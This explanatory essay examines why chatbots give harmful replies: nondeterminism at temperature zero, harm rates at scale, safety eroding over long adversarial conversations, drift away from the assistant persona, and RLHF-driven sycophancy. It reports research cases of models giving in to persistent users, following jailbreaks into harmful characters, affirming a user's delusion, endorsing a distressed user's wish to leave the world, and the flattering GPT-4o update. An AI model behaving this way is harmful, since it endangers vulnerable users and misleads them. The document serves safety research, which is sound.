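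The self-harm result makes chance a slightly less likely explanation when a small model gives a bad answer to a blunt request in a single message. It is weak evidence about actual self-harm incidents. Larsen used keywords to pick out the requests, and with only 15 of them, the true share of unstable ones could be as high as 18%. The tests used no system prompt and no earlier conversation, whereas a person in distress may talk to a chatbot for weeks without making a request that resembles a test item. A high stability score also doesn't show that a model is safe, because a model that complied all twenty times would get a perfect score.

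### Why temperature zero leaves some chance

In Larsen's tests, the same context often produced different replies at temperature zero, when they should all be the same. Llama gave five identical replies to 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 to only 17.6%.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for each word, and their order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. When the server is busy, it groups more requests into a batch,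 and the software splits up the arithmetic differently. This changes the words' scores very slightly, and if two words are almost tied, the model may pick a different one.

Many engineers had thought the same prompt got different answers because processors run in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines disputes this, because the same batch of requests gives the same result every time. A user's answer can vary because the batch also depends on what other people are asking at that moment.

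The company gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a separate speed test, the rewritten software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

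Rounding at temperature zero can only decide between words that were almost equally likely, whereas ordinary sampling at temperature 1 occasionally picks a word much less likely than the top choice. A harmless near-tie, such as the one over Feynman's birthplace, may still lead to harm indirectly by changing the course of the reply, but every later word must then be the most likely, or close to it, in its new context. A harmful reply at temperature zero is therefore hard to explain as a rare accident. Rounding also means that setting the temperature to zero won't reliably reproduce the reply a user received, even if an investigator has the right model and the full transcript.

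### Do the most capable models still vary?

Larsen's models are far smaller than the ones behind the leading chatbots, and larger models may behave differently. The best recent evidence on larger models comes from simple questions, not harmful requests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants.

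On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) explains a stricter score, which requires a model to answer all four variants in a family correctly across repeated attempts. By that standard, the same five models passed 85.8% of the families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. A user who tried one of these models once would get a good impression of its ability but overestimate its consistency.

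The gap would have been much larger if the models' errors were independent. With four attempts at each variant, a model must give sixteen correct answers to pass a family. If it was right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would pass 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of the families. At 98%, it would pass 72%. The leading models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on the same questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

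The benchmark overstates how often these models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Failing to count mugs is also very different from telling a student to die, and a model may be more consistent about avoiding the second because developers train for it. But the pattern matches Larsen's retry figures. In both studies, a minority of inputs on which the model failed repeatedly produced much of the variation that would look like random error in a single pass through the test.

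### What a constant harm rate adds up to

Suppose now that the harm really is spread evenly, so that every reply has the same small harm rate *h*, whatever the subject and however long the conversation. The chance of at least one harmful reply in *n* replies is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

With *h* = 0.2% and *n* = 500, this is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Replies read | At least one harmful reply, *h* = 0.2% | At least one harmful reply, *h* = 0.01% |
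| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 18% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 63% | 4.9% |
| 1,500 | 95% | 14% |

There is no drift in this table, so the five-hundredth reply is exactly as risky as the first. Yet someone who received the first harmful reply after 400 good ones would naturally conclude that the chatbot had deteriorated, and a company that compared long conversations with short ones would find harm in a far larger share of the long ones. To detect drift, the company would have to compare the harm rate *per reply* at different points in a conversation.

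The number of people harmed depends on how evenly the risk is spread. If 100,000 users each read 500 replies, and the average harm rate is 0.2%, they will receive about 100,000 harmful replies in total. If everyone faces the same rate, about 63,000 users will receive at least one. If all the risk falls on 1% of users, whose harm rate is 20%, only 1,000 people will be affected, but each will receive about 100 harmful replies.

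Even a very low average rate of harm matters for a large service. A service with 300 million users who each receive ten replies a day would send three billion replies daily. If one reply in a million were harmful, that would be about 3,000 harmful replies a day. If the failures were independent, the count would fall between roughly 2,890 and 3,110 on 95% of days, so the company could predict the daily total to within 4%, though not which users would be affected. At a rate of one in a billion, there would still be about three harmful replies a day.

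Ordinary testing can't detect harm rates this low. A company that samples 1,000 replies before release has one chance in a thousand of seeing a one-in-a-million failure.

### Forecasting rare replies from small tests

A test in which nothing goes wrong is still informative, because some contexts come closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use these differences in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

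The method estimates the harm rate of each query in the test and looks only at the highest ones. Let *Q*(*n*) be the harm rate that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for the riskiest queries, it follows approximately

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* · *n*^(−*β*)

where *C* and *β* are positive constants, which they estimate from the ten highest harm rates in the test. In other words, −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. The reason for expecting this comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar rare maxima.

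An invented example illustrates the formula. In a test, one query in 100 has a harm rate of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least one in 10,000. The values of −ln *Q* are 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *Q* by two thirds. The forecast harm rate is then about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000, and 6.5% for the worst in a million. Any failure in the test would have been random. Among a million users, however, there would probably be somebody whose message draws a harmful reply about one time in 15.

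To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small subsets of these requests to predict the worst request in much larger subsets. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to the scores. The simpler method also made the more dangerous error of forecasting too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

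Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. Such tests take little compute but leave out every other way of giving the same instructions. When Jones and colleagues instead sampled actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in 75% of cases their forecasts correctly predicted when the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

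They also calculated the chance of at least one harmful reply when every query gets a single answer. This is the exposure formula again, with a different harm rate for each query:

1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful response across many queries could be high even when no single query had a high harm rate. Large-scale use can therefore produce harm either by bringing in a few high-risk contexts that the test missed or by repeating a very small risk many times.

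The forecasts have only been checked for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, and they depend on the test queries resembling what users will send. This dependence is the more serious limit for chatbot incidents. A test made of single messages doesn't cover contexts that build up over hundreds of turns, and a person in a mental health crisis doesn't write like a model told to produce test queries. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the queries from past use or a small trial release. A company with logs of real conversations could apply the method to those.

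### One reply and the expected number

The number of harmful replies a developer should expect in a given period is

expected number = number of replies × average harm rate

The average harm rate depends on the model's training, instructions, filters and temperature, and on what users write. The number of replies depends on how many people use the product. Chance affects only which users receive the harmful replies, when they receive them, and how far the actual count differs from the expected one.

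"A random error" can fully explain a single reply if the harm rate is very low in that context and in similar ones. Whether it also explains the developer's record depends on how many such replies were expected. If a developer has good grounds to expect one reply like Reddy's in a year, the chance of seeing at least one is 63%, so a single incident needs no further explanation. The chance of four or more is only about 2%, so a fourth incident would be a reason to doubt the estimated harm rate. If the developer expected 1,000 and got 1,000, each reply might look random on replay, but the product's design and scale would have made that total likely.

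The same model can cause harm rarely in one service and often in another. If one reply in a million is harmful, a hospital service that sends 1,000 replies a day should expect one harmful reply in about three years, and may reasonably call it bad luck. A service that sends three billion replies a day should expect one every 29 seconds. A developer that knows this can't call the year's total an accident, even though any one of those harmful replies was random.

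Google's promise to prevent "similar outputs" assumes that Gemini's message to Reddy belonged to a class of replies that Google could make less frequent. To show that chance explained more than this one message, Google would have had to estimate the share of Gemini's replies that belong to this class and multiply it by the number of replies Gemini sends.

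## Do chatbots behave worse as a conversation grows longer, and why?

Two of the largest chatbot developers have admitted that their products can get worse as a conversation goes on. In February 2023, a week after Bing's chatbot opened to testers, Microsoft attributed the problems in long sessions partly to confusion and partly to the model's tendency to copy the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft thought most people would never see the copied tone, because producing it took "a lot of prompting". In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), the company said it hadn't entirely foreseen people using the chatbot for entertainment. Some testers' sessions had lasted two hours. Microsoft soon capped sessions at five questions.

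OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that some of the model's safety training "may degrade" in long ones. When a user first mentions suicide, ChatGPT might rightly suggest a crisis line, but many messages later it could give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

The weights stay fixed, but the training's effect on the replies can degrade as the context gets longer. Both companies were describing drift, and neither said how often it happened.

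### What the developers have measured since

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the reliability of the company's latest models above 95% in long conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI had picked scenarios likely to go wrong. Its other tests in this area are similarly hard. OpenAI typically uses very long conversations in which the earlier turns already contain bad replies from a past model.

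OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5's score on tests about delusions, psychosis and mania rose from 27% for the 15 August version to 93% for the 3 October version. Scores also rose from 51% to 98% on tests about emotional reliance on the chatbot, and from 87% to 93% on tests about users who intended to harm themselves. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores are a poor guide to ordinary use, and this selection probably accounts for part of the improvement.

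OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) addresses requests that look harmless alone but not after what the user said earlier. An update improved the rate of safe replies in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, so readers can't tell from it how safe long conversations now are.

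A model's harm rate can rise during a conversation without any drift in its behaviour. The same answer to a question about sleeping tablets may be harmless at the second turn but harmful at the sixtieth, if the user has since said that she wants to die. To keep the rate down, the model has to become more careful as evidence of danger builds up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains on tests in which typically no single message reveals the danger. It also describes the model as much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, including over longer exchanges.

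Anthropic has published results for single messages and for longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. It ran the tests without a system prompt. For the last column of the table, Anthropic had each model take over partway through real conversations that users had shared, in which older Claude models had sometimes replied badly.

| Model | Appropriate replies to a single message with clear risk | Appropriate handling of a longer conversation | Appropriate continuation of a real conversation |
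| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models score almost the same on single messages, but their scores spread over 30 points or more in the longer conversations. A company that tested only single messages would have thought Opus 4.1 nearly as safe as its successors. Still, the drop from one column to the next doesn't measure drift, because the scenarios differ and in the longer tests a model also loses marks for refusing too much or for pressing help on the user too insistently. Opus 4.5 even did better in the real conversations than in the invented ones, although some of the real ones had already gone wrong.

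Anthropic's results for its 2026 models show less change. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in longer conversations, though its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should have been. Anthropic reported some regressions in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 replied about suicide and self-harm, which changes to the system prompt largely fixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that these models performed about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations, but somewhat worse than other recent Claude models on single harmful requests.

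These results compare one model with another and don't track the harm rate within a conversation.

### A user who keeps asking

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tracked the harm rate through long conversations with three models whose weights are public: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. Each conversation started from one of two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a clinician and the other for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, Meta's model for classifying text as safe or unsafe, judged every reply.

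Salmani and Lewis measure depth by counting messages from both sides after the opening request, so depth 11 is the chatbot's sixth reply and depth 101 its fifty-first. Up to depth 11, each side produced two alternative messages at each of its turns, and the researchers followed every branch. This gave 2,048 paths per tree, and they built ten trees for each model and request. The tree grows too large beyond that depth, so they sampled 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request and ran them to depth 101.

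| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These are rates per reply at a given depth, so the decline can't be explained by longer conversations giving a constant harm rate more chances to produce harm. Averaged over the six rows, the safe share falls by 47 points between the first reply and the sixth, and by another 19 points over the next 45 replies. A test that stopped at the sixth reply would therefore catch about 70% of the decline, while a test with a single message would catch none of it.

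To test whether the simulated user had become better at eliciting harmful replies, Salmani and Lewis used Llama Guard to classify the user's messages too. More of these counted as safe over time. After depth 30 to 40, about half or more were safe for much of the rest of the conversation, while the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. If the chatbot had responded only to the latest message, its replies should have improved as the user's messages did.

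Salmani and Lewis are cautious about the simulated user's milder tone, because a message can look harmless and still pursue the same goal. Almost any classifier would rate the follow-up question "Can you go on?" as safe. The milder tone may also be a kind of drift, since the simulated user was a language model instructed to be persistent, and it may have followed those instructions less closely as the conversation grew.

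The study shows that such a decline can happen, but doesn't establish how common it is. It used only two requests and one judge. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that the increasingly hostile conversation around a reply may have influenced the judge's scoring, which would exaggerate the decline. The user was also designed to be adversarial. A person in distress may repeat a request just as persistently, but will also talk about other things, accept comfort or log off. Because each conversation continued after the first unsafe reply, the figures for later points in the conversations combine chatbots that had refused all along with chatbots that had given in long before.

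### Getting lost in ordinary work

A similar decline appears when nobody asks for anything harmful. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks that models normally receive in one message, such as writing a function, querying a database or solving a maths problem. They split each task into pieces and had another model, acting as the user, reveal at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be before a boy is ready for a snowball fight, and only later says how many snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

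Researchers ran each task ten times with each of 15 models, for more than 200,000 conversations in all. Performance was 39% lower on average when a task was split across several messages than when the model got it all at once. Splitting the tasks lost little information, since models that received all the pieces together as a list scored 95% as well as on the original wording.

Laban and colleagues then asked whether the models had become less able or less consistent. For each task they defined

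aptitude = *P*₉₀, unreliability = *P*₉₀ − *P*₁₀

where *P*₉₀ and *P*₁₀ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores over repeated runs. Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. On the same task, the best and worst runs were about 50 points apart. The models could usually still do the work, but whether they did it on a given occasion had become much more a matter of luck.

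Chance affects the result early in the conversation, when models tended to propose a complete answer before they had all the information. They filled the gaps with assumptions, then built on that answer when the missing facts arrived. They also gave too little weight to the middle of the conversation and wrote long replies that introduced further assumptions. Two models that reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

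Lowering the temperature didn't solve the problem either. When GPT-4o received the whole task at once, lowering its temperature from 1 to 0 cut its unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In conversation, its unreliability stayed at around 30 points, even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Rounding differences like those Thinking Machines described may explain this.

Starting with incomplete information, rather than conversation length, mainly explains this result, which is often cited as evidence that chatbots get worse in long conversations. In a smaller experiment with 31 tasks, Laban and colleagues split each task into two to eight pieces. Performance dropped with two pieces, and further splitting made little difference. The curve therefore looks like a step, whereas Salmani and Lewis found a continuing slope.

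Another of their experiments shows that the earlier conversation itself lowers the model's score. After giving the task in pieces over several messages, the user restated every piece in one final message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 on four of the tasks, up from 59.1 without the restatement. But it scored 90.9 when it got the same list of pieces with no conversation before it. The last message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the difference of 14 points must come from what preceded it. For GPT-4o mini, the difference was 18 points.

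In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, a follow-up with newer models, Handa and Azad (2026) found the same pattern in a weaker form. They turned 750 questions that require several facts into conversations and tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemma 4. Answer quality fell by 17% when the models relied on memory, and by 11.7% when software also searched a collection of documents using everything the user had said so far. Unreliability rose by 47%, while the best runs stayed relatively stable.

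The smaller numbers are not good evidence that the problem is shrinking. The tasks were different, and several of the ten models were as old as those in the earlier study. Handa and Azad also scored each conversation by its best answer, which favors models that answer several times over those that answer once. They traced some of the loss to the search software, which is separate from the model and found worse documents when the question arrived in conversational fragments.

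### Fading instructions and earlier concessions

One proposed explanation for drift is that the system prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. When a language model computes a new word, it divides a fixed total of attention across the context. If it did so evenly, a 500-word system prompt would get half the attention in a 1,000-word context and 1% in a 50,000-word context. Real models learn to favour some parts of the context, so the loss is smaller, but the instructions still compete with a growing conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on this idea, including a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found models departing from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation.

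Leins and colleagues tested whether repeating a model's instructions during a conversation reduces drift. They told four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who talks to a friend about school. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, four judge models repeatedly rated the student's symptoms on a clinical questionnaire. Without any intervention, the student's behaviour drifted. Restating the full description of the student reduced the drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%.

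This supports the idea that fading instructions cause some of the drift, though there may be other causes. Each restatement applied only to the student's next reply, so it was unlikely to fix the problem permanently. But a third kind of message, delivered in the same way, reduced drift by 87%. Another model wrote this message, a short correction based on which symptoms had become too weak or too strong. Telling the model what it was doing wrong evidently helped more than reminding it of its instructions. The comparison is somewhat biased in the correction's favor, since the model that wrote it saw the same questionnaire items that the judges used for scoring.

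Fading instructions cannot fully explain harmful replies, because developers train most of a chatbot's limits into its weights during post-training. Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 without a system prompt and still found that it handled longer conversations much worse. A system prompt doesn't necessarily lose its effect over a conversation either. The safety instructions on Anthropic's own website improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations.

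A second explanation is that the model reads its earlier replies as part of the context and tends to stay consistent with them. Anthropic says this is why taking over a conversation that has already gone wrong is a hard test. Laban and colleagues observed that models rely on their early answers in ordinary work, which looks like the same tendency.

A model that has learned to recover from one kind of mistake in its earlier replies may still carry on with another. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of the real conversations about mental health and self-harm, but in a similar Anthropic test for sycophancy, the model changed course appropriately in only 10%. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 37%, which Anthropic attributes to training that emphasised pushing back. The two tests aren't equally demanding, because Anthropic hadn't selected the sycophancy conversations for bad replies.

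Concessions could produce a steep decline even if length had no effect at all. Suppose that a chatbot which has just refused gives in at its next reply with probability *a*, and that one which has just given in goes back to refusing with probability *b*. The share of safe replies at reply *k* is then

*s*ₖ = *s*\* + (*s*₁ − *s*\*)(1 − *a* − *b*)^(*k* − 1), where *s*\* = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 15%, *b* = 7% and 96% of first replies safe, the share of safe replies falls to 50% at the sixth reply and 32% at the fifty-first, close to the averages of 49% and 31% in Salmani and Lewis's experiment. In this calculation, a chatbot that has refused forty times is no more likely to give in than one that has refused once. The share falls only because a chatbot that gives in tends to keep doing so.

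The match proves little, since two adjustable numbers can easily be made to fit two averages. The calculation also predicts that the curve will be flat after about twenty replies, but Salmani and Lewis saw it fall further near the end. Concessions might therefore explain the steep early part, while something else causes the slow decline that follows. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future tests report the fraction of chatbots that give in for the first time at each reply and the fraction that recover, which would help to settle this.

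### Moving away from the assistant character

The third explanation is that a conversation could pull a model away from the character it was trained to play. Pre-training on human writing enables a model to continue text in the voice of almost any character. Post-training then makes it respond as one particular character, a helpful assistant. If post-training ties the model only loosely to that character, it could shift towards another during a conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for signs of this inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

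As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lu and colleagues wrote five versions of instructions for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. They had each model answer the same 240 questions under every version, and used another model to discard answers that didn't fit the role. They then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a point for each role, and did the same for the model's ordinary replies, with no role assigned.

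The points for the roles varied most along one direction. At one end were fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts, and at the other were evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The ordering of the roles was almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92, and the ordinary assistant lay close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as

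*v* = (average activation of the ordinary assistant) − (average activation over all the roles)

and measured the position of any reply by projecting its activations onto *v*. A high value means that the model is internally close to its usual assistant character.

A model's position on the axis affects its replies. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations towards the assistant end, the models produced far fewer harmful replies to jailbreaks that assigned them a harmful character. Pushing the other way made them more likely to claim a human name and life story, and strong pushes produced mystical prose in two of the models. In models that had not yet been post-trained, the assistant direction favoured therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The assistant thus seems to draw on characters that the model had already learned from human writing.

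To track how the position changes during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had three leading models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. The models being tested stayed near the assistant end throughout coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three tested models did this, whichever model played the user, and without any jailbreak attempt. They had no system prompt, so losing track of one cannot explain the drift. Length alone was clearly not enough to cause drift in these conversations, since the coding conversations could be just as long.

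The model departed from its usual character after messages that asked it to reflect on its own nature, describe inner experiences or write in a particular voice, and after messages that disclosed emotional pain. Practical questions, technical explanations and requests to edit a text kept it in character. The departure after disclosures of emotional pain is the worrying one, because that is when a vulnerable user most needs the usual character's limits.

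Lu and colleagues tested whether a reply's distance from the assistant end is linked to harm. They assigned a role in the first turn of a conversation, recorded the position of the reply, and then asked a harmful question, using 2,750 different openings and 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the model answered the harmful question. The correlations were moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, which means position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in the harm rate. Harmful replies were very rare close to the assistant end, but a distant position is not harmful in itself. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet a model playing the demon gave more harmful replies.

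Some of the simulated conversations show how this could lead to an incident. One user told Qwen that it was becoming conscious and later mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen had been guarded at first, but by then it was far from its usual assistant character. It told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality", and encouraged the theory. In another conversation, Llama said it had a special bond with a distressed user and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. The experimenters replayed the same user messages while capping the models' activations to keep them near their usual character. The replies became more cautious and directed the distressed user towards other people.

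Language models or researchers played all of these users, and the three chatbots were much less capable than the leading models of the time. Lu and colleagues also left out models that reason before answering. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the products that hundreds of millions of people use drift along the same line.

### Does drift build up, or does it follow the last message?

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mainly on what the user has just written, and much less on where the model was before. This is evidence against the idea, suggested by the word "drift", that a model moves a little further with every message. They used the meaning of each user message to predict where the model's next reply would fall. The latest message alone explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in the *change*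 from the previous reply. Salmani and Lewis, however, saw replies get worse while the user's messages grew milder, which suggests that the conversation's history matters a great deal.

The figure of 10% needs some care, because a low value is to be expected even if the latest message is the only thing that matters. Suppose the position depends on the latest message plus random noise, and the message explains a share *R* of its variation. If the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of *ρ*, the share of the change that the latest message explains is

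*R*(1 − *ρ*)² / (2(1 − *Rρ*))

For *R* = 0.65 and *ρ* = 0.56 this is about 0.10. A correlation of that size is quite plausible, since someone who talks about grief in one message usually does so in the next. The two figures are therefore consistent with each other without any build-up. They would be surprising if each message's effect on the model added to the effects of all the earlier ones, because the latest message should then predict the change well.

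Effects could still build up over a conversation in other ways. Lu and colleagues point out that a user's sixtieth message depends on the first fifty-nine turns. A sentence such as "You're the only one who understands" predicts a reply far from the assistant persona partly because people write it late in a certain kind of conversation. Nobody can tell from recorded conversations alone how much of the effect comes from the sentence and how much from the history behind it.

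The two studies also measured different things. Lu and colleagues predicted a position inside the model, while Salmani and Lewis counted unsafe replies. Position and harm were only moderately correlated, so other factors could also affect harm. In one of Lu's examples, a jailbreak had made Qwen act as a trader in illegal information, and a series of ordinary practical questions then brought it back to its normal position on the axis. The return helped. Qwen had been complying consistently, but it refused the next harmful request in half of the replays. It still complied in the other half, whereas without any jailbreak these models answered harmful questions in under 5% of cases. This suggests that the earlier part of the conversation still had an effect that the position didn't capture. However, this is a single conversation, and the request may have been an easy one.

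The experiment by Laban and colleagues with restated tasks supports the same conclusion. Although the last message contained the whole task, GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower with the conversation history than without it. On balance, it seems likely that the latest message largely determines the character in which a model replies, and that the model's own earlier replies separately affect what it will say. No published experiment has tested both effects together on harmful replies.

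An investigator could test these explanations by extending the earlier replay series, in which the last user message stays fixed. The gardening conversation in that series separates the effect of length from that of content, but it can't separate the effect of the user's earlier messages from that of the chatbot's earlier replies. To do that, the investigator has to rewrite the chatbot's side of the conversation. The table gives the harm rate each explanation predicts for the same last message.

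| What comes before the last message | Only the last message matters | The user's earlier messages matter | The chatbot's earlier concessions matter | Length matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Same in every row | Low | Low | Low |
| The original conversation | Same in every row | High | High | High |
| The original conversation, with the chatbot's harmful replies rewritten as safe ones | Same in every row | High | Low | High |
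| An equally long conversation about gardening | Same in every row | Low | Low | High |

If several explanations are true at once, the rates will fall between these extremes, and their sizes will show how much each explanation contributes. Distinguishing a harm rate of 30% from one of 45% takes about 160 replays per row, and the investigator would need to repeat the comparison with many different conversations. Anthropic's test with real conversations comes close to the second row but lacks the third, which would require running the same conversations again with the older models' bad replies corrected.

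With an open model, the investigator could also record the position on the Assistant Axis in each row. If drift works through the assistant character, the harm rate should vary with that position, and capping the activations for the final reply alone should remove most of the difference between the rows. The replays by Lu and colleagues can't show this, because they capped the activations throughout the conversation. The capped model gave better replies from the start, so it reached the final message with a different history.

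## How does training give a chatbot a disposition to agree?

In several of the conversations described so far, the chatbot went wrong by agreeing with the user. The tendency to endorse what a user believes or wants when doing so is inaccurate or unwise is called sycophancy. The best-documented case of a company accidentally making a chatbot more sycophantic is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days.

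### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement from the same week, OpenAI said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

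The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Stored memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

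Before launch, the new version did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the good test results, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was unlikely to detect a model that pleased people at the expense of good judgement. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward signal had trained the model to get thumbs-up ratings, so such a model would probably score well.

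The retraining is the likely cause, since the behaviour appeared with the update and OpenAI responded by restoring the older model. It is much less certain which part of the retraining was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no results for a version trained without the thumbs signal. The theory of how chatbots learn from human ratings gives some independent reason to suspect that signal.

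### How ratings change the replies

The usual method of training on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score *r* that accounts for the raters' choices. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that a rater prefers reply *y* to reply *y*′ is

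1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))))

so two replies with equal scores each win half the time, and a reply that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time. Finally, the developers train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with (the base model).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this procedure does to agreement. If training finds the best balance between the reward and the penalty, the new probability of reply *y* to prompt *x* is

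*p*_new(*y* | *x*) = *p*_base(*y* | *x*) · exp(*β* *r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*

where *β* is the strength of optimisation and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore reweights the replies that the base model could already give, and a higher score means a larger weight.

Suppose that a user states a false belief and 30% of the base model's replies agree with it. Agreeing earns one more unit of reward than correcting. At strength 1, training multiplies the weight of the agreeing replies by *e*, or about 2.72, compared with the others. The share that agree becomes

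0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) ≈ 54%

At strength 2, the multiplier is about 7.39 and the share is 76%. The two cases differ only in how strongly training optimizes for the raters' preference.

The general result holds for any pattern of rewards. Let *A* be 1 if a reply agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not. Then

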